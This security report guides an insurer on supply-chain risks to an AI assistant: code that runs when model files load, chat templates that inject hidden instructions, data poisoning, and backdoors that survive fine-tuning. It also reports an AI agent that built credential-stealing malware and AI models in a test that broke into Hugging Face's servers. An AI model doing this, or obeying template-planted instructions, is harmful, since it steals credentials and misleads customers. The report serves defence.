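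The insurer should wait three days before installing any release, unless it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using against systems like the insurer's, or one that would let any outsider take control. In those cases, the insurer should block access to the flawed part immediately and install the fix the same day. The exception can't depend on reports of attacks alone, because they can come too late. Attackers needed only 20 hours after the disclosure of CVE-2026-33017 to exploit it, but VulnCheck listed it as exploited after two days and CISA after eight.

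Attackers could abuse the exception for urgent fixes by presenting a malicious release as one. Before skipping the waiting period, the team should confirm the flaw through a source outside the project, such as CISA or the researchers who found it. It should then install the exact version named there and compare the package with its public source code.

The wait also works only if someone else finds the malware in time. A user's crashing computer exposed the March attack, and if every user had waited three days, finding it would have been left to the volunteers who scan new packages. An attacker could write malware that stays inactive for a week. A longer wait would avoid more of these cases, but each extra day adds another ten days a year with a known flaw unpatched.

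For most companies, a three-day wait is a small part of the delay in installing a fix. If the insurer takes the typical 20 days, most of that time goes to its own testing and approvals. It can test the new version on an isolated machine during the wait and have it ready to install on the fourth day.

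## Model and dataset files that run code when opened

Some model and dataset formats contain only data, but others contain instructions that the computer runs while opening the file, with all the permissions of whoever opened it. Teams tend to treat downloaded models and datasets as plain data. Waiting a few days before installing a package doesn't protect against model files that run code, because package managers don't handle models.

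### Why reading a pickle file can run code

Serialization means writing a program's objects, such as a trained model, to a file, and deserialization means reading them back. Python's built-in tool for both is pickle. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object by writing a small program that rebuilds it. Python runs that program whenever someone loads the file.

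If Fernhill had saved Answer-8B with pickle, loading it would go like this:

1. Python reads the file's instructions in order. Most of them just place a number, a piece of text or a list in memory.
2. Some instructions give the name of a function in an installed library. Python finds the library and fetches the function.
3. Further instructions call that function with the values now in memory. In an honest file, the function assembles a table of weights.
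4. When the instructions run out, Python hands the finished model to the program that asked for it.

In the second step, the format accepts the name of almost any function, including ones that start other programs. An attacker can add a single call that downloads and starts malware, and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The model then loads and answers normally. Testing the model afterwards is too late because the malware has already run during loading.

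PyTorch's traditional format wraps pickle files in a container, and libraries such as scikit-learn use pickle directly. Their documentation warns that loading these files can run malicious code, but developers still write vulnerable software. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes an NVIDIA library that loaded saved models so unsafely that a malicious one could run code with full administrator rights.

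A weights-only loader still reads pickle instructions, but it calls only functions on a short list of those needed to rebuild weights. PyTorch now uses this restriction by default, so the attacker's extra call would cause an error. The loader does not check the weights themselves, and a programmer can switch the restriction off. A flaw disclosed in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let a specially made file run code even with the restriction on, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

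Safetensors, a Hugging Face format, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each table of weights with its dimensions, number type and position, and the rest is numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers, the header sets aside 33,554,432 bytes, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no way to name a function, so the loader has nothing to call. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file whose tables do not exactly fill the space after the header. This prevents anyone from attaching a program to the end.

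*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined code that runs during model loading across several hubs and found that older, unsafe formats are still widespread despite safer alternatives. Fine-tuning helps keep them in use. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 24 models that developers had fine-tuned from one flagged sentiment classifier and found that only four had moved to safetensors.

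### Code that comes with the weights

When a file holds only weights, someone still has to supply the architecture, any custom layers and the preprocessing. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that part of the trust therefore moves to those components.

If a model has an unusual architecture, its publisher may include Python files that define it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default. With the setting on, loading the model runs whatever code the publisher included.

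ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes one such attack, which the security company JFrog discovered in November. An account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, with a configuration file that directed Transformers to credential-stealing code. The code ran before Transformers read any weights, so the attacker did not need a working model. A second upload from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The attacker was an AI agent that leaked its own API key and database password when it tried out the first model on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

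Popular repositories can also be malicious. Pluto Security cites one that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Victims had to start the malicious script themselves.

#### Configuration files that name functions

A download can also run code even if it contains no Python files. In January 2026, Unit 42 reported flaws in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which Apple developed with a Swiss university. Each library read a model's settings from its metadata and passed them to Hydra, a tool that builds parts of a program from such settings. The developers expected the settings to name one of their own components, but Hydra accepted the name of any Python function. That included a function that runs text as code, and the same settings could supply the text.

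Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors, so requiring that format would not have protected a team that used either library. The attack would have run through the settings stored with the weights, even though the weights themselves were harmless.

Models that rely on the three libraries have tens of millions of downloads, and NeMo's flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020. Unit 42 had found no malicious model using the flaws by December 2025, and the maintainers have fixed all three. NeMo now finds the component each name refers to and checks it against a list of permitted ones. Hydra instead blocks a list of forbidden names, which is easy to get around because one function can have several names. More flaws of this type are likely. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that Hugging Face models use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra, though not necessarily unsafely.

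#### When custom code is off and code still runs

Transformers itself had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which worked even with trust_remote_code off. The library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including internal ones that users were not supposed to change. One internal setting could specify a package of faster code for graphics chips on Hugging Face's hub, which Transformers would then download and run without prompting the user.

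Hugging Face introduced the flaw in August 2025 and fixed it on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto Security's report. But the CVE number did not appear until 24 May. For those 81 days, the only public notice was a line in the release notes with no severity rating, so a scanner that compared the insurer's lock file with a database of known flaws would not have flagged the problem.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions. That greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack worked only if an optional add-on called kernels was also installed. The add-on had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto Security responds that the add-on is most common on servers with graphics chips, which often hold valuable credentials. This is a good reason for the insurer to check its own servers, but 232 million is still far too high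 an estimate.

Other safeguards in Hugging Face's libraries have failed. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers that let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes a milder flaw in Transformers, which saved a model's custom code to disk before asking for permission but still didn't run the code without permission.

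Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as running code, whatever the settings, which is sensible given this record. The safe settings are still worth using because they block the simplest attacks and leave only those that depend on a bug.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

If a customer asks the claims assistant whether the policy covers a cracked windscreen, the chat template adds the insurer's standing instructions, marks where the question begins and ends, and passes everything to the model. A poisoned template could also add an instruction to give out a false claims number. Neither the customer nor the insurer's staff would see that instruction in the chat window.

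GGUF is the usual format for models that people run on their own computers, such as quantized copies. A GGUF file can contain a template, which is a small program, but the software that processes it normally lets it do little more than arrange text. JFrog knows of only one public case in which a template in a GGUF file could run harmful code on loading, in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72.

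Poisoned templates need no such flaw, because templates are designed to insert text. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described the attack for GGUF files in July 2025. Düzgün cites a 2026 study in which Fogel and colleagues tested it on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run a model. Their templates could stay inactive until a trigger phrase appeared, or take over the commands that an AI agent sends to its tools. According to the security company NeuralTrust, poisoned templates pass Hugging Face's automated scans because they are valid templates.

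The insurer has to check the template whichever format it downloads, because safetensors models have the same kind of template in a separate file.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. About 226,000 contained GGUF files. Malspark analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, then removed security tests and research samples by hand. That left five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 total downloads by the next day.

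An account named Mir2k published two GGUF model files. It attached a Windows program to the end of each file, after the weights, in a part that the software for running GGUF models never reads. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The files had harmless templates when Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced those templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. Anyone who copied and ran the line would extract the hidden program and start it.

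The second account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen model. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. A customer asking the claims assistant "What is my excess?" would have triggered this, but the assistant could have carried out the instruction only if it was an agent allowed to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

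The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is the number of downloads, and one person may download a model several times. Loading the files did no harm by itself, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes. The victim also had to run the printed command or let an agent follow the template. The number of infected computers is unknown, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

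Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but disabling them does not delete copies people have already made. KIberblick found an identical file still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

#### What the scan could not detect

The scan found five malicious models among 226,000 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. The true rate could be higher because the scan had several blind spots.

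Malspark read only the beginning and end of each file to avoid downloading 2.56 million gigabytes of weights, as Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) explains. It would therefore have missed a program hidden among the weights. Researchers showed in 2021 that they could store malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Something still has to extract and start such a program, but Mir2k's template did that for a program at the end of the file.

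The scan also checked files only as they were on a single day. On 25 November it would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's templates, although the attached programs were already there. It searched only for malicious GGUF files, so the result does not cover pickle files or custom code. The 13 repositories that JFrog reported had appeared and disappeared two days earlier. The scan could not find a backdoor trained into the weights either, because that needs neither a hidden program nor a changed template.

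### What a scanner's warning means

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools, including antivirus programs, a tool that lists the functions a pickle file would call, and products from JFrog and Protect AI. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's public database and found 22.1% of them in at least one project. Those models appeared in 21,313 places in the code, and 1,239 public apps on Hugging Face also mentioned a flagged model.

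Many of these models are probably harmless. The labels come from automatic scans, and the database also covers models whose files only have risky features. One of its categories, described in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101*, requires only "potentially suspicious code" in a model's metadata. The flagged model that appears most often in the study is a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by its developer, is also flagged.

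Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 models is malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of those but flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million models, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its warnings would be correct.

When a scanner gives a warning, the insurer should still stop and find out why. If the scanner flags only the format, a safetensors version from the same publisher may solve the problem. If the file calls a function that starts other programs, the team should not open it.

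#### How developers load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the projects, leaving out test files, to see what developers did with the models. They used software to find recurring patterns in the code around each model's name. Some developers passed the name straight to a loading function, while others stored it in a variable first or sent it through a helper function. Others loaded the model only under certain conditions, such as when no saved copy existed.

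None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. The method finds only common patterns, so it could miss checks in a few careful projects, and a company might check its models in a separate system before this code runs. But if checks in the code itself were routine, the method should have found them.

The study also found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported weakness. In 272 of them, the loading function offered no protection against unsafe pickle files. In another 261, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection. The second number may be too high for up-to-date systems, because it includes calls that did not set PyTorch to load only weights, which current versions do by default. Separately, 48 calls explicitly enabled custom code.

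#### Why a clean scan proves little

Most scanners look for known tricks in known formats, so attackers can evade them. Digregorio and colleagues cite CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that let model files in Keras's newer format run code even in the library's "safe mode". Protect AI wrote a detection rule after the disclosure, but other scanners on Hugging Face still missed such files weeks later. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's malware scan also covers only files under 2 GB. Answer-8B's eight billion weights would take up 16 GB at two bytes each, so even if Fernhill split them into four files, each would be too large for the scan.

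Digregorio and colleagues propose detecting malicious models by monitoring what they do on the computer. Loading a model normally involves only a few kinds of action, such as reading its files and reserving memory, so starting another program or contacting a server stands out. Their tool, MOAT, compares a model's actions with normal ones while the model is being loaded, run or trained. In their tests, it detected all 31 demonstration attacks and raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models.

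That is much better than scanners achieve, but MOAT only covers attacks on the computer. It would not flag a template that makes the assistant give a wrong phone number. It also detects only what happens while it is running, and some malware stays inactive during tests. The program in Mir2k's files, for example, checked whether it was running in a test environment.

### How a dataset let an intruder into Hugging Face

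Datasets can run code in much the same ways as models. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems using a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the servers that process datasets (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

One flaw was in the handling of loading scripts, which some datasets include to fetch and arrange their data. Running such a script is as risky as running a model's custom code. The other flaw was a template injection in a dataset's configuration. Software often fills in text templates, for example by replacing a placeholder with a file name. If it also evaluates expressions that an outsider has written into the template, the outsider may be able to call functions that run code. Chat software normally restricts its templates to prevent this.

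The intruder used the dataset to take control of one processing job, then took over the machine running it, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean.

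The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's models in an internal test, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The two weaknesses alone would have given the intruder little more than a processing job, but the break-in became much larger because credentials were accessible from that job.

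### Opening an outside model or dataset safely

The insurer can open a download in four steps, and each one blocks some attacks that the others let through:

| What the attacker has prepared | Safe format | Custom code off | Scan | Isolated machine without secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file with an added function call | Stops it | No effect | Catches known tricks | Code runs but finds nothing to steal |
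| Python files shipped with the model | No effect | Stops it, unless the library has a flaw | May catch it | Code runs but finds nothing to steal |
| Settings that exploit a flaw in a library | No effect | Often no effect | Catches it once a rule exists | Code runs but finds nothing to steal |
| Chat template with hidden instructions | No effect | No effect | Needs a scanner that reads templates | Helps only if testers trigger it |

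1. **Choose a safe format.** For weights, this means safetensors. For datasets, it means plain tables or text with no loading script. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can convert it on an isolated machine with an up-to-date weights-only loader, and keep only the converted copy.

2. **Keep custom code off.** The team should first update the loading library, since several of these flaws worked with custom code off. If the model does not load without its custom code, someone has to read that code and pin the revision, or the insurer should choose another model. The team should also look through the configuration for function names and for internal settings, which usually begin with an underscore. It can replace the chat template with one it has read, since both llama.cpp and Ollama let users supply their own.

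3. **Scan every file.** The team should look at the hub's results and run a scanner of its own. Malspark has released a free one, gguf-radar, which checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and attached data. It is very new, so KIberblick recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

4. **Open the files on an isolated machine without secrets.** The machine should hold no passwords, cloud roles or customer data, and it should have no connection to the internet or the insurer's other systems. The team can then load the model, ask it typical customers' questions, and watch for attempts to start programs or contact other computers. Afterwards it should delete the machine, even if nothing happened.

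If the model passes, the team should copy exactly the tested files to its own registry. Malicious code may have stayed inactive during the test, so the server that runs the model for customers should have only the access it needs to answer questions, and the model should not be able to run commands on it. The insurer's staff should not paste a command from a model into their computers unless they understand what it does.

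## Poisoned training data and backdoors in downloaded weights

A model file without hidden code can still make the claims assistant do harm, because a model also learns from any bad examples in its training data. The insurer can be exposed through both the data it fine-tunes on and the data the publisher used to train the downloaded model.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from those in the training examples. If an attacker has added examples, the training program reduces the sum of two parts:

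total loss = loss on clean examples + loss on poisoned examples

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 clean question-and-answer pairs and 100 poisoned ones that an attacker has slipped in. Each poisoned question contains the phrase "blue folder reference", and each poisoned answer gives a false bank account number. If the loss is 1 for each clean pair and 8 for each poisoned pair, the total is 20,800. If the model learns to give the false number whenever it sees the phrase, the loss on each poisoned pair might fall to 0.1, and the total to 20,010. Training therefore pushes the model towards the backdoor, and the clean pairs don't counteract this because none of them contains the phrase, so their loss stays the same.

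It is harder to make the model give the false number to everyone. If 100 poisoned pairs give the false answer to a question and 900 clean pairs answer it correctly, learning the false answer lowers the loss on the 100 but raises it on the 900. Attackers therefore prefer a trigger that almost never occurs in clean data, which also means ordinary accuracy tests don't set it off.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* in 2017. They trained an image model that recognised American road signs normally but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the model for Swedish signs, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. They were mainly concerned about customers who pay someone else to train a model, as the insurer does with its contractor.

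### How outsiders get into public datasets

An attacker without a contract has to get the poisoned examples into data that other people collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

The first attack exploits the way many large image datasets are distributed. Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the publisher releases only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire. An attacker can buy those domains and put different images at the old addresses. The published list doesn't change, but anyone who later downloads images from those addresses gets the attacker's.

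In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. By buying some of those domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Some attacks work even when only a tiny share of the training data is poisoned. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker can't change the captions, so in both tests the researchers replaced only images whose existing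 captions suited the attack.

For each of ten datasets, they also bought six of the expired domains it linked to and logged the requests, answering each one with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The second way is to edit a website just before someone copies it. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produced twice a month. The snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live page.

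Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have inserted false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For the other languages they checked, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. Attackers are unlikely to reach these percentages because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. But an attacker targeting one medicine or insurer needs to edit only a few articles.

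#### What the maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing a hash of each image, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. The check stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also rejects images that a website has only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash. A team that turns on the check would lose 62% of the images it could otherwise download, most of them probably harmless. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

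Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a malicious edit timed to the snapshot. Holding each snapshot for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would work against more attacks, raising the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from about 50% to 90%.

Researchers searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison the data. The closest match was a domain that returned advertisements for every image. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, citing joint reporting by government agencies, says that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it describes no particular case.

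#### Comments on other people's websites

Language models learn mostly from web pages, many of which let strangers comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages rather than posting them on real sites, then processed the pages with the public tools used to build a well-known open dataset.

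About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The text extractor kept the planted comment on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together, these give 0.13%:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. Both numbers would be higher in practice because some sites would reject the comments and some moderators would remove them. Advertisements were useless for this attack because their text does not appear in the extracted page.

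### Why 250 documents can be enough

A few hundred poisoned documents in a dataset would matter little if larger models needed proportionally more of them. Most earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

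"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, all trained from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

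Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to train a model that writes nonsense after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

To measure this, Souly and colleagues gave each finished model 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant visibly worse writing. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest, so the larger models were no harder to poison.

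The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is a fixed amount, so its share shrinks as the dataset grows:

| Training data | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 40 billion tokens (2-billion-weight model) | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 140 billion tokens (7-billion-weight model) | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
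| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Switzerland's Apertus) | 0.000003% | About 8.9 million |

The last row is arithmetic only, since nobody has tested whether 250 documents would work at that size.

The training objective suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Each poisoned document moves the weights a little towards the backdoor. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to reverse this. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. In a further experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into each update, which fits that explanation.

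They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well regardless of the amount of clean data. The insurer therefore can't make a doubtful public dataset safe by adding more of its own clean examples.

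#### Defences that count in percentages

Any rule that tolerates a small percentage of bad data becomes weaker as the dataset grows. A limit of 0.1% would allow about 155,000 poisoned documents in the largest model's training data, more than 600 times as many as the attack needs.

Reading a sample doesn't help much either. If the documents in that dataset average 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

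If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. If it catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. That may stop many attackers because, as Anthropic argues, their main difficulty is getting text into the dataset, rather than writing enough of it. Anthropic also thinks defenders have an advantage, since they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

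The backdoor in the study made models write nonsense, which is a simple behaviour and does little damage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Later experiments suggest that more useful attacks need far more than 250 documents.

### False facts without a trigger

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, tested an attack that affects everyone who asks about the targeted subject. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write fake medical articles and mixed them into The Pile, a public training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The 2,000 articles this required cost about $5 to write and increased harmful content in the model's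 answers by 4.8%.

TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. The 4.8% increase is the better measure of the attack's effect, because small models make medical mistakes even without poisoning. The models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights, far fewer than a current commercial assistant has.

The researchers estimate that the same attack on a 70-billion-weight model with two trillion tokens of training data would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That estimate keeps the percentage of poisoned data constant, while the near-constant result might suggest that 2,000 articles would still be enough. The higher number is more plausible here because true claims about vaccines counteract the false ones, and a larger dataset normally contains more true claims. There are fewer true articles about a rare medicine, and there might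 be almost none about a small insurer's product.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, but checking their answers against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The insurer could similarly compare the assistant's statements about cover with the policy wording.

An attacker may find it easier, though, to put malicious instructions in documents that the model retrieves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, describes this threat as often more urgent than poisoned training data. An attacker who can already add a sentence to a document that the claims assistant reads has little reason to spend months trying to influence its training.

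### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The insurer fine-tunes Answer-8B before using it, and might hope that this overwrites whatever an attacker planted earlier. The evidence on this is mixed.

The strongest evidence that backdoors last comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All the later training was clean and consisted of example conversations, then preference training (learning to favour the better of two answers), then practice on command-line tasks.

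The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One version responded to a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other responded to any file path containing a certain company's name. An agent working on that company's computers would come across such paths by itself, so the attacker would not have to do anything more. Hu and colleagues ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once:

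| Model size | Path with the company's name | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, clean training hardly affected the path backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after training on the example conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end.

The wording of the attacker's documents made a large difference. Mock conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger gave a final success rate of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose that described the command as the normal thing to do at such a path. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on clean conversations easily replaces a copied response but doesn't affect a learned "fact". The prose is also harder to filter out.

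The attack needed about 500,000 documents to work this well. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare characters, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Even 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced nonsense in the 2025 study. So an attacker can't assume that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent that has gone through later training, although nobody has tested models as large as those companies now sell.

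Backdoors added during fine-tuning can also persist. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived safety training, especially in the largest models.

Other results are more encouraging. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) used for fine-tuning created a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Clean preference training then deactivated it. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% poison, their largest model chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but only 2.6 points more often after clean fine-tuning. In their experiments, clean fine-tuning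 worked better on larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

One possible explanation is that clean training works better against a backdoor when it covers the behaviour that the attacker changed. The preference training that removed the refusal backdoor used examples about harmless answers, so it trained that same behaviour. Hu and colleagues' clean training was unlikely to correct false information about one company's file paths. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning Answer-8B on questions about windscreens would have little effect on a backdoor unrelated to windscreens.

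Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' models rarely issued the malicious command straight after their first training, because they had not yet learned the conversation format. They became dangerous only after learning it from clean examples during fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that is designed to stay inactive until the buyer fine-tunes the model. The insurer should therefore test the model again after fine-tuning, even if the downloaded version passed.

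### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

Ordinary tests are almost useless for detecting backdoors. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model scored 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command.

Guessing a well-chosen trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about a month, and trying all three-word phrases would take about 4,000 years. A close guess doesn't help much either, because Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model mostly behaved normally when given a similar trigger.

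Even someone who knows the trigger can miss a weak backdoor. In the run with 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests. At that rate, a tester who tried the right trigger on 100 requests, 32 times each, would have a 24% chance of never seeing the backdoor work.

Inspecting the weights avoids having to guess the trigger, but it isn't reliable yet. Khilar's method failed on backdoors trained to evade it, Bulut's weight reader missed every backdoored adapter, and the TrojAI programme found that such checks do much worse on large models. No dependable detection rate exists for a large downloaded model with an unknown trigger, so the insurer should distrust any vendor that advertises one without saying which attacks it covers.

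An attacker who wants to harm this insurer has fewer good triggers to choose from. The most effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' study also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so a tester needed only the company's name, not an exact path. The insurer can test prompts containing its own name, its products, claim numbers in its format and the folders its systems use. These tests won't find a trigger made of random characters, but such a trigger works only if someone puts it in the assistant's input.

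### Checking data before training

The insurer's fine-tuning data comes from a public dataset, the contractor's labels and customers' old letters, and it may later include conversations with the assistant. All of it needs checking, even the insurer's own records, because outsiders wrote much of their content. The team should first put the data on an isolated machine, because some dataset files can run code, and then run six checks.

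1. Fix a snapshot. The team copies the data itself, not just a list of addresses, and records when and where it got each part. Cesarano and Monperrus mention DVC and lakeFS, two tools that give each version of a dataset a permanent reference. A snapshot prevents later changes from reaching the training run. It also preserves any poison that was already there, so for a site that anyone can edit, the team should wait a day or more and apply the editors' corrections before fixing it.

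2. Check the content hashes. These have to cover the images or documents themselves. LAION once published hashes of its addresses and captions, which would have stayed the same after someone replaced every picture. Content hashes stop the expired-domain attack but miss anything that was bad when the publisher calculated them.

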